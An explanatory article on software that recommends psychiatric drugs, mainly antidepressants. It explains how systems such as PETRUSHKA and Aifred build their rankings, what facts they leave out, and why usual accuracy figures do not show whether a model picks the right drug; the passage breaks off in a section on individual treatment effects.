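# Software that recommends psychiatric drugs, and how a physician can check the basis of a recommendation

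## The prescribing decision and the software that advises on it

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or suggestions about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. In some of these systems, which advise on psychiatric drugs, the physician enters facts such as the patient's age, symptoms and past treatment, and the software lists medicines, often ranked and sometimes with a predicted outcome for each. Most of the research concerns antidepressants for major depressive disorder, the condition physicians usually mean by "depression". Less research covers bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

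### Choosing a first antidepressant

A physician prescribing an antidepressant has many options and few strong reasons to prefer one on effectiveness alone. Lam, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) list 31 antidepressants, 17 of them first-line, in *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a national guideline. They advise that any of the 17 is a suitable first choice once the physician has weighed side effects, cost, symptoms and the patient's wishes. Eight drugs have evidence of a better response rate than their comparators, but only by 5 to 10 percentage points.

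Much of what is known about these differences comes from network meta-analysis, a statistical method that links trials through the drugs they share, so researchers can compare two drugs even if no trial tested them against each other. In *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) pooled 522 trials with 116,477 patients and found that all 21 drugs worked better than placebo. Between one drug and another, the odds ratios for response ranged from 1.15 to 1.55 (1 would mean no difference), with wide uncertainty around most of them. If one drug helps 50% of patients, those ratios mean that a better drug would help roughly 53% to 61%.

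These are averages over everyone in the trials. Cipriani and colleagues had only group-level data, so they could not check whether the best drug depends on a patient's age, sex or severity of illness. Other researchers have looked for features that predict which drug will work best for a patient, mostly without success. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), Gregory Simon of the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute writes that clinical subtypes of depression did not predict response to specific medications, and that genetic tests and brain imaging gave no reproducible predictors either. A few symptoms help a little in choosing a drug. For example, Lam and colleagues report that duloxetine and related drugs do more for patients who also have pain.

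The drugs differ more clearly in their side effects. Mirtazapine tends to increase appetite and weight. Bupropion causes fewer sexual problems than most other antidepressants, and paroxetine and venlafaxine are the most likely to cause symptoms when the patient stops taking them. For many patients, the best reason to choose one drug over another may be to avoid the side effect they would mind most.

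*Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes matching drug to patient as too often a matter of trial and error. According to the paper, a fair trial of an antidepressant takes six to eight weeks, but most antidepressant prescriptions in British primary care run for less than 30 days, so many patients never get one.

The best-known figures on how well a first drug works come from STAR*D, a large American trial that started every patient on citalopram and offered further treatments to those for whom it didn't work. Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, reanalysed the records of 3,110 of its patients. On citalopram, 25.5% reached remission and 40.5% responded, while 34.5% left the study at that step. Remission rates then fell with each further treatment,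 from 21.3% at the second step to 10.4% at the fourth. The original investigators reject this reanalysis, chiefly because of the patients it leaves out. The dispute over the total across all four steps is bitter, but it hardly affects the figures for the first drug. Psychiatric News' *STAR*D Findings May Guide Treatment Recommendations* gives the investigators' own remission rates on the same scale as 26.6% in primary care and 28% in psychiatric clinics, with remission taking 6.7 weeks on average. Because the trial had no placebo group, it can't show how many of those patients would have recovered without the drug.

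About one patient in four is well after the first drug. Software that chooses better could raise that share considerably, if a better choice exists for the individual patient and the data can reveal it.

### How studies measure the result

Response usually means that the patient's symptom score has fallen by at least half. Remission means that the final score is below a set cutoff, low enough that few symptoms remain. A patient can have one without the other. For example, someone whose score on the PHQ-9 questionnaire drops from 24 to 12 has responded but is still moderately depressed.

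Discontinuation means that the patient stopped the drug or changed to another for any reason, usually within eight weeks. In the trials that Cipriani and colleagues pooled, it means that the patient withdrew from the study. Tomlinson and colleagues chose it as the main outcome for testing their own software because it combines the patient's and the physician's judgments of whether the drug works and is tolerable. Discontinuation is easy to count but harder to interpret. Lam and colleagues advise physicians to consider a higher dose or a different drug if the symptom score has fallen by less than 20% after four weeks. If a physician follows that advice and switches drugs, the switch counts as a discontinuation, while a patient who keeps taking an ineffective drug isn't counted.

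Four rating scales supply most of the scores. On all of them a higher number means worse symptoms.

| Scale | Measures | Who scores it | Range | Common cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) | Depression | Patient | 0–27 | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from 20; remission at 4 or less |
| Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, 17 items (HAM-D, HDRS or HRSD) | Depression | Clinician | 0–52 | Remission at 7 or less |
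| Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) | Depression | Clinician | 0–60 | Remission at 10 or less |
| Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) | Anxiety | Patient | 0–21 | Elevated from 8; remission at 4 or less |

The remission cutoffs for depression come from Lam and colleagues, and the GAD-7 cutoffs come from *Mental Health Changes in US Transgender Adults Beginning Hormone Therapy Via Telehealth*. The Hamilton scale is the oldest of the four, and researchers still often treat it as the gold standard, as in *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of a Smartphone App–Led Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* gives 5 points as a clinically relevant change on the PHQ-9, which is useful for judging a trial that reports a difference of one or two points between groups.

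Researchers use different cutoffs for remission. The studies reviewed in *Economic evaluation of interventions for treatment-resistant depression* define it as a MADRS score of 10 or less, below 12, or 12 or less, and *WISE-Therapy*, a psychotherapy trial, required 7 or less. A patient who ends with a score of 11 is therefore in remission in only some of these papers. Changing the scale can matter as much as changing the cutoff. In *Associations between commonly used patient-reported outcome tools in postpartum depression clinical practice*, 24% of the women in remission on the Hamilton scale were not in remission on the PHQ-9, and 22% of those not in remission on the Hamilton scale were in remission on the PHQ-9. So if one program reports a remission rate of 40% and another reports 30%, the difference may be due only to their using different questionnaires.

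### Four kinds of software

Programs that suggest psychiatric drugs differ most in what produces the suggestion.

Some programs apply rules that experts wrote by hand, usually from a guideline. The four-week advice of Lam and colleagues is a typical rule, and a programmer could encode it in a few minutes. Pigott and colleagues describe a decision support system of this kind in STAR*D. It used measured symptoms, side effects and adherence to guide physicians on the dose. A physician who doubts a suggestion from such a program can read the rule behind it.

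Learned models are formulas whose numbers are fitted to data on past patients. One example is PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford that ranks antidepressants by their predicted results and by the side effects the patient most wants to avoid. No one writes the rules that match patients to drugs in a learned model, and often it contains no short rule that a physician could read.

A third group starts from a laboratory test or a brain measurement. Genetic panels mostly test genes that affect how the body handles a drug, and the software uses the results to recommend which drugs to prefer or avoid. *Pharmacogenomics-Guided Pharmacotherapy in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder or Bipolar Disorder* compares this kind of prescribing with usual care over 24 weeks.

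Language models are trained on text and write answers to questions. A physician who asks ChatGPT what to prescribe for a case is using one. The answer includes fluently written reasons, but the model generates these as text too, and they may not describe what produced the suggestion.

A developer can combine these, for instance by putting a language model in front of a set of guideline rules, and each part then needs its own check.

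### What lies behind a recommendation

Suppose a program ranks duloxetine first for a 52-year-old man with depression and back pain. The basis of that recommendation has three layers.

One is the evidence and data: which trials, patient records or guidelines went in, which patients they covered and which outcomes they recorded. If the program draws on the trials that Cipriani and colleagues pooled, it rests on studies of initial treatment, and the researchers warn that their results cannot guide the next step after a first drug has failed. If this man has already tried two antidepressants, that evidence comes from patients at an earlier stage of treatment.

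A recommendation also depends on the method that turned the evidence into a ranking, including how much weight it gives to symptom relief relative to side effects. When Cipriani and colleagues looked only at trials comparing drugs head to head, duloxetine had one of the higher dropout rates. A formula that gave more weight to patients staying on their drug would probably rank duloxetine lower from the same evidence.

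The last layer is the application to this patient, meaning which facts about him the program used, where they came from, and how it handled missing information. Suppose he takes ibuprofen for his back and nobody entered it. Lam and colleagues warn of a risk of gastrointestinal bleeding when patients combine such painkillers with several common antidepressants, including those in duloxetine's class. The suggestion would then need another look, even if the evidence were excellent and the formula sound.

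There are practical reasons for a prescriber to want all this. The physician signs the prescription and answers for it, and "the program ranked it first" is a poor answer if things go wrong. (American law also takes an interest: one test of whether such software escapes regulation as a medical device is whether the clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations.)

The physician also has information about the patient that the program lacks. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery et al., 2025) lists the many predictors behind PETRUSHKA, including smoking, body mass index, migraine and statins, but not alcohol use or liver disease. Duloxetine is one of the antidepressants with a higher risk of liver injury, so a physician who knows that the man in the example drinks heavily has good reason to look further down the program's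 ranking. But she can only correct for the omission if she knows that the program doesn't consider drinking. Otherwise she may reasonably assume that the ranking already accounts for such an obvious factor.

The physician also has to discuss the drug with her patient. Lam and colleagues expect the prescriber to discuss risks and benefits, say how long the drug takes to work, and warn of side effects beforehand. If the software only ranks the drugs, she can say very little when he asks why she recommends this one and not the one that helped his sister.

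Some suggestions will be wrong. If the program's medication list omits a patient's ibuprofen, the physician can easily catch the error if the screen shows that list, but has almost no chance if it shows only a drug name and a percentage. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it, increases the risk that the physician will miss the error.

### Whether proof of benefit could be enough

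Physicians already prescribe many treatments they cannot explain. In a paper meant to help physicians choose between antidepressants, Cipriani and colleagues remark on how little anyone knows about how these drugs work. Physicians still prescribe sertraline, because patients in randomised trials did better on it than on placebo. Software arguably should not face a stricter rule. If patients do better when their physicians use a program, a physician who refuses to use it until somebody has explained the neural network may be doing those patients a disservice.

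In PETRUSHKA's randomised trial, fewer primary care patients stopped their first drug, but the reason is still unknown. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive that it would take a larger study with a different design to learn whether the shared decision, the questions about preferences or both were responsible.

*Restoring STAR*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the trial's original investigators as saying that the particular drug matters less than following a rational plan, with adequate doses and regular monitoring. If so, the reasons behind a software ranking hardly matter, because a patient given the second-best drug would do almost as well. The paper's own data make this hard to accept in full. Among patients who added a second drug to citalopram, remission was nearly identical with bupropion (25.0%) and buspirone (25.8%), but new suicidal thoughts appeared in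 3.6% of the bupropion group and 13.9% of the buspirone group. Xu and colleagues had not expected this difference and want other researchers to replicate it. If it holds up, a program that predicts only remission could rate two drugs as equal even though one carries a much higher risk of suicidal thoughts.

The comparison with drugs seems right about the method layer. A physician does not need to follow a neural network's arithmetic, or the pharmacology of serotonin, if a good trial shows that patients benefit. The comparison works less well for the rest of the basis. Physicians who cannot explain how sertraline lifts mood still know its dose, its interactions and roughly what sort of patient took part in the trials, and they would not prescribe it without knowing those things. A tablet is the same for everyone, but a program gives different advice to different people. It can benefit patients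 on average in a trial and still give bad advice for a kind of patient who was rare in it. A physician cannot learn from a trial result that somebody forgot the ibuprofen. Developers can also change the program after the trial ends, while a drug's molecule stays the same.

In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Cipriani said that developers need to prove their tools are effective, and he warned against trusting any tool automatically, since a prediction may fail for patients unlike those used to build the model. When the University of Oxford (2026) announced the PETRUSHKA result in March 2026, it said this was the first time anyone had shown a mental health prediction tool to be effective. Oxford is not a neutral judge of that, but if the claim is roughly right, a physician considering almost any other program of this type cannot rely on a trial and has to examine the basis of its recommendations.

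## How a learned model ranks antidepressants for one patient

PETRUSHKA is a good program to examine first because its developers have published most of the calculation behind its ranking. The patient and physician use it together during the consultation. Using it takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). The patient answers questionnaires and picks the side effects to avoid. The physician adds the patient's illnesses and other medicines, and can exclude unsuitable drugs. The program then shows three antidepressants. For each, it gives the predicted chances of side effects and up to five dots for the strength of the recommendation. A drug's name appears only after someone selects that drug.

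The dots are based on three kinds of forecast for each drug: the patient's symptom score after eight weeks, the chance of stopping the drug by then, and the chance of each of 30 side effects. For all three, Ostinelli and colleagues predict the outcome on one reference drug, for which they have plenty of data, and then adjust that prediction for each of the other drugs.

### The forecast on fluoxetine

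Fluoxetine is the reference drug for symptoms and discontinuation. The researchers wanted to know how ordinary patients do on it, and trial volunteers are a selected group. So they used QResearch, a database of anonymised primary care records covering more than 25 million people in England. Over 1.5 million of them had a depressive disorder, and the analysis included the 187,757 of those who were taking fluoxetine.

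Comparing fluoxetine with other drugs in the same records would have been risky because of confounding by indication, the distortion that arises when doctors choose drugs for reasons that also affect the outcome. For example, a GP may prefer mirtazapine for a thin patient who can't sleep. If patients on mirtazapine then do worse, the cause may be the drug or the insomnia that led the GP to choose it. A forecast for one drug doesn't require this comparison, but it still describes the sort of patient English GPs give fluoxetine.

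Two models predict the symptom score from the patient's characteristics. One is a ridge regression. An ordinary regression gives each characteristic a coefficient and adds up the contributions:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × starting severity + …

The computer picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors on past patients. With dozens of characteristics, some coefficients will be large by chance. Ridge regression therefore minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ × (b₁² + b₂² + …), which pulls every coefficient towards zero unless the data strongly support it. Ostinelli and colleagues also let the effect of a continuous characteristic, such as age, change across its range, so that ten extra years can matter more at 60 than at 30.

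The other model is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a curved or kinked function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is close to the recorded scores. The layers let the network represent combinations that nobody specified, such as insomnia mattering more in older smokers. However, nobody can read these combinations from the weights the way they can read a regression coefficient.

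A third model, which the researchers call a meta-learner, combines both forecasts into one. It is also a neural network, and in effect it learns when to rely on the regression and when to rely on the other network.

The researchers filled gaps in the GP records by multiple imputation. They made ten complete copies of the data, each with plausible values in place of the missing ones, then analysed each copy and combined the results. GPs record the PHQ-9, while most of the trials used the Hamilton scale, so the researchers used a validated method to convert predicted PHQ-9 scores into Hamilton scores. The two scales often disagree about individual patients, however, and any such disagreement carries over into the forecast.

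### From fluoxetine to the other drugs

The adjustment for each of the other drugs comes from randomized trials. Drug companies gave the researchers individual participants' records from 130 double-blind trials, covering about 40,000 people who took one of 16 antidepressants or a placebo.

No trial compared all 16, so the researchers linked the trials by network meta-analysis, which adds the differences found in separate trials. Suppose that patients on sertraline end up 1.1 points lower on the Hamilton scale than patients on fluoxetine, and that in other trials patients on duloxetine end up 0.5 points higher than patients on sertraline. Patients on duloxetine should then end up 0.6 points lower than patients on fluoxetine. If trials that compared the two directly found a difference of 1.0 points, the combined estimate falls in between, say at 0.8, with more weight given to the more precise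 evidence. These numbers are invented, as are all the patient figures in the worked examples below. The addition is reliable only if the trials enrolled broadly similar patients. With individual records, the researchers could also estimate how the difference between two drugs changes with the patient's age, sex or symptoms.

The forecast for any drug is then a sum:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + effect of X relative to fluoxetine

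If the model predicts that the 52-year-old man with depression and back pain will have a Hamilton score of 14.0 after eight weeks on fluoxetine, it predicts 14.0 − 1.1 = 12.9 on sertraline and 14.0 − 0.8 = 13.2 on duloxetine.

Adding to or subtracting from a probability of discontinuation can push it below 0% or above 100%, so Ostinelli and colleagues use odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds on one drug divided by the odds on another. Suppose the man has a 25% chance of stopping fluoxetine, and drug X has an odds ratio of 0.85 compared with fluoxetine.

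- Odds on fluoxetine: 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.333
- Odds on X: 0.333 × 0.85 = 0.283
- Probability on X: 0.283 ÷ 1.283 = 0.22, or 22%

The 22% estimate is less certain than it looks. If the trials are compatible with any odds ratio between 0.70 and 1.03, his chance of stopping X could be anywhere from 19% to 26%, and it is unclear whether X is better than fluoxetine. A ranking that uses only the 22% estimate still places X above fluoxetine.

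The researchers used a different reference drug for side effects because QResearch's records of them were too poor to use. They used trial data instead and chose paroxetine, which had the most participants (5,720). Only 12 of the 30 side effects had enough data for a model based on the patient's own characteristics, and the researchers dropped any such model that did little better than chance. For the remaining side effects, they used group-level trial results. The predicted risk of a side effect may therefore be specific to this man or an average for everyone on the drug, and a bar on a chart looks the same in both cases.

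### Which facts can change the order

The model adds the same fluoxetine forecast for each drug. If the man smokes, and smoking raises his predicted score on fluoxetine from 14.0 to 15.5, his predicted scores on sertraline and duloxetine also rise by 1.5 points, and sertraline stays 0.3 points ahead.

Prognostic prediction forecasts how a patient will do whichever drug he takes, while differential prediction forecasts how much better he will do on one drug than on another. Only differential prediction can help with the choice of drug. Most inputs to PETRUSHKA's symptom forecast are prognostic, such as smoking, body mass index, ethnicity, migraine, diabetes and statin use, which all go into the fluoxetine model. The characteristics available from the trials, which can shift one drug's forecast relative to another's, are far fewer: age, sex, the total Hamilton score and seven of its items,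 covering suicidal thoughts, insomnia early and late in the night, two forms of anxiety, general physical symptoms and insight.

The patient's characteristics cannot change the order of the drugs for discontinuation, because the model uses the same odds ratio for a given drug in every patient. These ratios come from the group-level data behind Cipriani and colleagues' review. A drug with an odds ratio of 0.85 always ranks ahead of fluoxetine, but the size of the gap varies. It is 1.4 percentage points for a patient with a 10% chance of stopping fluoxetine, and 4.1 points for one with a 50% chance. The side-effect forecasts also use fixed odds ratios.

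Migraine mostly affects how well the patient is predicted to do on any of the drugs, though a physician who reads that the program "takes account of" migraine will probably assume that it affects which drug comes first. The design seems reasonable, because researchers have had little success finding features that predict which antidepressant suits which patient. An error in the fluoxetine forecast (4.56 points on average in the developers' own testing) also does less harm to the ranking than its size suggests, because it shifts every drug's predicted score together.

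### One value from three outcomes

The program now has a symptom score, a probability of stopping and 30 probabilities of side effects for each drug. To rank the drugs in one list, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

Ostinelli and colleagues use multiple-criteria decision analysis, a standard method for choosing between options that differ in several ways. The method converts each outcome into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and takes a weighted average of the scores. In the first version of PETRUSHKA, efficacy, discontinuation and side effects each have a weight of 0.333.

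Here is how that works for two invented drugs.

| | Efficacy | Discontinuation | Side effects | Value at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Drug B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Drug B comes first. Drug A is the more effective of the two, though, and a patient who is desperate to get well might want efficacy to count for more. Let efficacy have a weight of w, with the other two outcomes sharing the rest equally:

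value of A = 0.70w + (0.60 + 0.40) × (1 − w)/2 = 0.50 + 0.20w

value of B = 0.60w + (0.60 + 0.70) × (1 − w)/2 = 0.65 − 0.05w

The two values are equal at w = 0.6. Above that, drug A ranks first, although the predictions are the same. Whether w should be 0.33 or 0.7 depends on what the patient cares about, so data from trials or databases can't determine it. The ranking therefore contains a value judgement, and in PETRUSHKA the developers made most of that judgement.

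PETRUSHKA divides the side-effect third of the score among specific side effects according to the patient's answers. This step is probably the most personal part of the calculation, and it needs no machine learning. Suppose drug A's side-effect score of 0.40 is the average of 0.10 for sexual problems and 0.70 for weight gain, while drug B's 0.70 is the average of 0.90 and 0.50. If the patient worries only about weight gain, the whole third goes to weight gain. Drug A then scores (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.70)/3 = 0.67 and drug B scores (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.57, so A moves to the top.

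Preferences can shift weight only within that third, so a patient who would accept any side effect for a better chance of recovery cannot enter that preference. Tomlinson and colleagues originally planned to give preferences a larger role. Patients' and clinicians' values would help decide which outcomes to aim for, including efficacy, and both groups would be able to enter a drug they preferred.

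The effect of a one-third weight also depends on the end points of the efficacy scale. The man's forecasts on sertraline and duloxetine differ by 0.3 Hamilton points. If the efficacy score covers the whole Hamilton range, from 0 to 52, that difference changes the score by less than 0.01. If it covers only the range from his best drug to his worst, say from 12.5 to 14.5, the same difference changes the score by 0.15 and may well decide the ranking. Anyone checking such a program needs to know the end points as well as the weights.

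The method also double counts to some extent, because it treats the three outcomes as independent although discontinuation already reflects the other two. A drug that causes a lot of nausea loses value under side effects and again under discontinuation. Even when the three outcomes have equal weights, tolerability probably accounts for more than a third of a drug's overall value.

### The Aifred system

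Aifred Health, a company in Montreal, built a clinical decision support system that avoids the weighting problem by predicting a single outcome. It estimates the patient's probability of remission on each treatment and ranks the treatments by that number. In the example above, this is equivalent to giving efficacy a weight of 1, so drug A would always come first. The system leaves side effects, and what the patient thinks of them, for the physician and patient to discuss.

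Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, describe the model. They started with 57 studies and kept 22, run between 1991 and 2016, with 9,042 adults who had at least moderate depression. (The later trial paper says 21 studies.) The model covers eight single drugs and two combinations:

| Treatment | Patients in the data |
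|---|---|
| Citalopram | 2,311 |
| Paroxetine | 1,502 |
| Duloxetine | 1,428 |
| Venlafaxine | 988 |
| Fluoxetine | 662 |
| Bupropion | 628 |
| Sertraline | 606 |
| Escitalopram | 544 |
| Extended-release venlafaxine with mirtazapine | 188 |
| Escitalopram with bupropion | 185 |

The researchers lost most of their variables by merging so many trials. One group of datasets had 1,415 variables and the other had 624, but only 183 appeared in both. Of those, 41 were complete enough to use, and an automatic selection step kept 26. Education and income, which had helped predict remission in the team's earlier work, were lost at this stage. An earlier Aifred model, described in *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression*, used data from 5,032 people and covered only six drugs.

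The 26 inputs are the treatment, age, sex, race or ethnicity, and answers to 22 questions about symptoms, including guilt, several kinds of insomnia, anxiety, appetite, weight loss, agitation and suicidal thoughts. They go into a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which is small by current standards. To rank treatments for a patient, the program runs the network ten times, changing only the treatment, and records the probability of remission each time. It doesn't use a reference drug or add up separate effects. Because the drug and the symptoms go through the same layers, the ranking can in principle depend on the patient's symptoms, with early insomnia favouring one drug and agitation another.

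In practice, the model ranked escitalopram first for 860 of the 875 patients whom Benrimoh and colleagues had set aside for testing, and bupropion last for 665. The lower places varied more, with venlafaxine second for 368 patients, duloxetine for 242 and venlafaxine with mirtazapine for 184. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that escitalopram had the highest remission rate in their data and does well in published meta-analyses. They argue that the rest of the list is still useful to a patient who has already tried escitalopram or can't take it. This is a fair point, but a physician who sees escitalopram at the top learns almost nothing about her patient, because the model ranks it first for nearly every patient.

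Aifred's developers pooled patients across trials, which can also bias the comparison between drugs. A network meta-analysis keeps the benefit of randomisation by comparing patients within each trial before combining the trials. Under their contracts, Aifred's developers had to keep the drug companies' data apart from the rest, so they trained models on each set separately and then merged them. Within each set, however, a model learned from the patients of different trials together. If a drug's patients came mostly from a trial with sicker people, the drug can look worse than it is. STAR*D is an obvious concern because its citalopram patients knew what they were taking and, according to Benrimoh and colleagues, more of them had chronic or recurrent depression than patients in the other studies. The network cannot directly adjust for this difference because its 26 inputs don't include the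 number of earlier episodes or the length of the current one.

The researchers looked into this problem by fitting one regression with patients' characteristics alone and another that added features of the studies, such as blinding and location. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 64.6%, and a measure of explained variation from 0.10 to 0.14. They judge the difference too small to matter clinically. They may be right, but the differences between antidepressants are also small, so an influence of this size could still move a drug up or down a few places in the ranking.

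The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than two weeks in a trial, because they considered that too short to judge remission. The data therefore don't include, for example, a patient who quit after five days because of nausea. The percentage on the screen is closer to the chance of remission for people who can tolerate the drug for two weeks than for everyone who starts it.

The physician sees the patient's predicted probability of remission on each treatment, the average of those probabilities across all ten treatments, and the 43% remission rate in the training data. She also sees the five answers that most influenced each prediction. These are identified by feature attribution, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs according to how much each contributed.

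Besides the network, the system has a separate set of hand-written rules from the 2016 edition of the Canadian guideline. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, by Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, describes these rules and reports the trial in which physicians used the system. At every visit, the rules take the patient's current treatment, the severity of the depression and the change in the PHQ-9 score, and return the guideline's options and standard doses. The network's percentages appear on the page where the physician picks a treatment, normally at the first or second visit. A physician can look up a suggestion to raise the dose in week four because it comes from the guideline, but she can't look up the basis for the order of the drugs on day one, which comes from the network.

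### A model built from records alone

Researchers at George Mason University in Virginia have developed a decision aid that interviews the patient by text, extracts the medical history and recommends one of 14 antidepressants. It is based on the health records of 58,446 people with major depression in All of Us, a large American research programme, who had tried antidepressants 466,752 times in total (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026, *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*).

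Few of these records contain a symptom score at the right moment, so the researchers count a patient as a responder if she took the drug for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another antidepressant. This is easy to find in records, but staying on a drug isn't the same as getting better. For example, physicians often prescribe trazodone in low doses for sleep, and a patient who takes it every night for three months counts as a responder even if she is still depressed. Because doctors chose the drugs, confounding by indication also affects every comparison between them. PETRUSHKA's developers avoided this problem by taking their comparisons from trials.

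The records include 18,471 different diagnoses, 2,642 medicines and 5,001 procedures, far more than a trial collects. It is hard to get the equivalent facts from a new patient, who may remember half of them and describe them in her own words. Shawon and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated conversations, in which a language model played patients with real medical histories and varying health literacy. The aid's first guess at the medical concept behind a patient's words was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. When its guesses were less accurate, its recommendations were also worse. For example, a patient who mentions "my morning pill for my nerves" may mean fluoxetine, and the program may not recognize it.

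PETRUSHKA's developers filled the gaps in their training data with ten sets of plausible values. Aifred's developers averaged five such sets into one, which discards the information about how uncertain the filled-in values were. When a physician uses Aifred, the system does not run until every question is answered. The software therefore doesn't fill in missing answers itself, but a patient who doesn't know an answer has to guess.

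### What each system leaves out

| | PETRUSHKA | Aifred model | George Mason aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by | Symptoms, discontinuation and side effects, a third each | Probability of remission | Probability of staying on the drug for ten weeks without a switch or addition |
| Treatments without their own forecast | Desvenlafaxine, levomilnacipran, nortriptyline; all combinations | Mirtazapine alone, vortioxetine, psychotherapy | Antidepressants outside its 14, which share one category |
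| Dose | Not an input | Assumes at least the guideline's minimum dose | The definition of response counts weeks, not dose |
| Examples of missing facts | Alcohol use, liver disease, family history, number of earlier episodes | Other medicines, physical illnesses, earlier treatments, side-effect preferences | Whatever the patient omits or the program fails to recognise |

A drug is usually missing from a model's ranking because the developers lacked data on it. Ostinelli and colleagues asked manufacturers for trial records, and some refused, so those companies' drugs cannot appear in PETRUSHKA's top three, however well they might suit the patient. Aifred's developers included a treatment in their model only if they had data on at least 100 patients who received it. The Aifred screen still lists the other guideline treatments, but without a percentage, which a hurried physician could mistake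 for a poor score. Mirtazapine, for example, has no percentage because the developers had no data on it as a single drug. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that data on such treatments would probably have improved the model.

None of the three recommends a dose based on the patient's characteristics. Tomlinson and colleagues had planned to include dose among the predictors, along with family history, earlier episodes and the length of the current one, but the final list includes none of these. PETRUSHKA also has no input for a relative's response to a drug, so it cannot take into account which drug helped the man's sister.

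The Aifred model also leaves out earlier treatment, which is a more serious omission. It makes predictions only for the first choice of drug and does not adjust them after a drug has failed. If a patient took escitalopram for eight weeks without benefit, and her symptoms and other answers were unchanged, the model would give her the same percentages as before, with escitalopram still ranked first.

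Leaving race out of a model can alter its recommendations. George Mason University (2026) reports that the same research group compared models built for African American patients with general models that ignored race. Judged by whether patients stopped the drug, the specific models did better for every antidepressant studied, and the general models tended to recommend drugs that worked less well for these patients. The researchers treat race as a proxy for factors such as poverty, discrimination and poor access to care, which the records capture badly, and stress that it is not a biological cause here. PETRUSHKA asks about ethnicity but uses it in the fluoxetine forecast, where it can't favour one drug's symptom score over another's. The Aifred network could use ethnicity to reorder drugs, but only 696 of its 9,042 patients were of African descent, spread over ten treatments.

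Even when a fact is an input, the program may not use it as a physician would expect. Neither PETRUSHKA nor the Aifred model has a separate input for the man's back pain. PETRUSHKA can register it through the Hamilton item for general physical symptoms, but that item combines backache with headache and tiredness, so the calculation can't isolate the best-known reason for giving him duloxetine. PETRUSHKA's handling of his ibuprofen is more troubling. It uses the answer to a question about anti-inflammatory painkillers to help predict his symptoms and his chance of stopping treatment, but a physician who sees the question could reasonably conclude that the program is checking for interactions. The 30 side effects it covers don't include bleeding, withdrawal symptoms or emotional blunting. If she is worried about combining ibuprofen with certain antidepressants, she has to exclude those drugs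 herself before the program draws up its list.

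## Tests of predictions on past patients

Developers usually test a model on past patients before anyone uses it with new ones. They give the model the facts recorded at the start of treatment and compare its forecasts with what happened later. These tests are quick and put nobody at risk, and almost every published accuracy figure for this kind of software comes from one. But most of these figures measure how well a model forecasts a patient's outcome, and a physician can have a very good forecast without knowing which drug to prescribe.

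### Accurate forecasts and the choice of drug

A model might give one patient a 50% chance of remission on drug A and 48% on drug B, and another patient 20% and 18%. The large difference between the patients might help a physician decide whom to see again soon. But the predicted chance of remission is two percentage points higher on drug A for both patients, so the predictions give no reason to prescribe them different drugs.

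Discrimination, the ability to separate patients who have an outcome from those who don't, is usually reported as the AUC (area under the curve). For remission, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who remitted a higher predicted chance of remission than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

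A hypothetical test includes 400 patients, half like the first patient and half like the second, with half of each group on each drug. If the model's forecasts are exactly right, its AUC is 0.67. Swapping its forecasts for the two drugs makes it prefer B by two points for everyone, which is always the wrong advice, but lowers the AUC only to 0.66. Nearly all of the score comes from distinguishing patients with good prospects from patients with bad ones.

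Calibration doesn't reveal the error either. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of remission do remit. The model with the swapped drugs is well calibrated, since its predictions are never more than two percentage points from the true rate. AUC and calibration, as developers usually report them, mainly test prognostic prediction, but choosing a drug depends on differential prediction.

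The same problem occurs with real data. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* compares two models on data from a trial that randomised 1,032 patients to switch or combine treatments. The models, a logistic regression and a machine-learning method called gradient boosting, had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76 respectively and nearly the same calibration. If they disagreed about whether a particular patient should switch, those figures would not help her physician decide which model to believe.

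### Scoring a rule for choosing treatments

Ideally, researchers would check a model's differential predictions against the individual treatment effect. Qin, Katzman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects for Depression in Longitudinal Therapy Switching Settings*, write it as

ITE(a, b) = Y(a) − Y(b)

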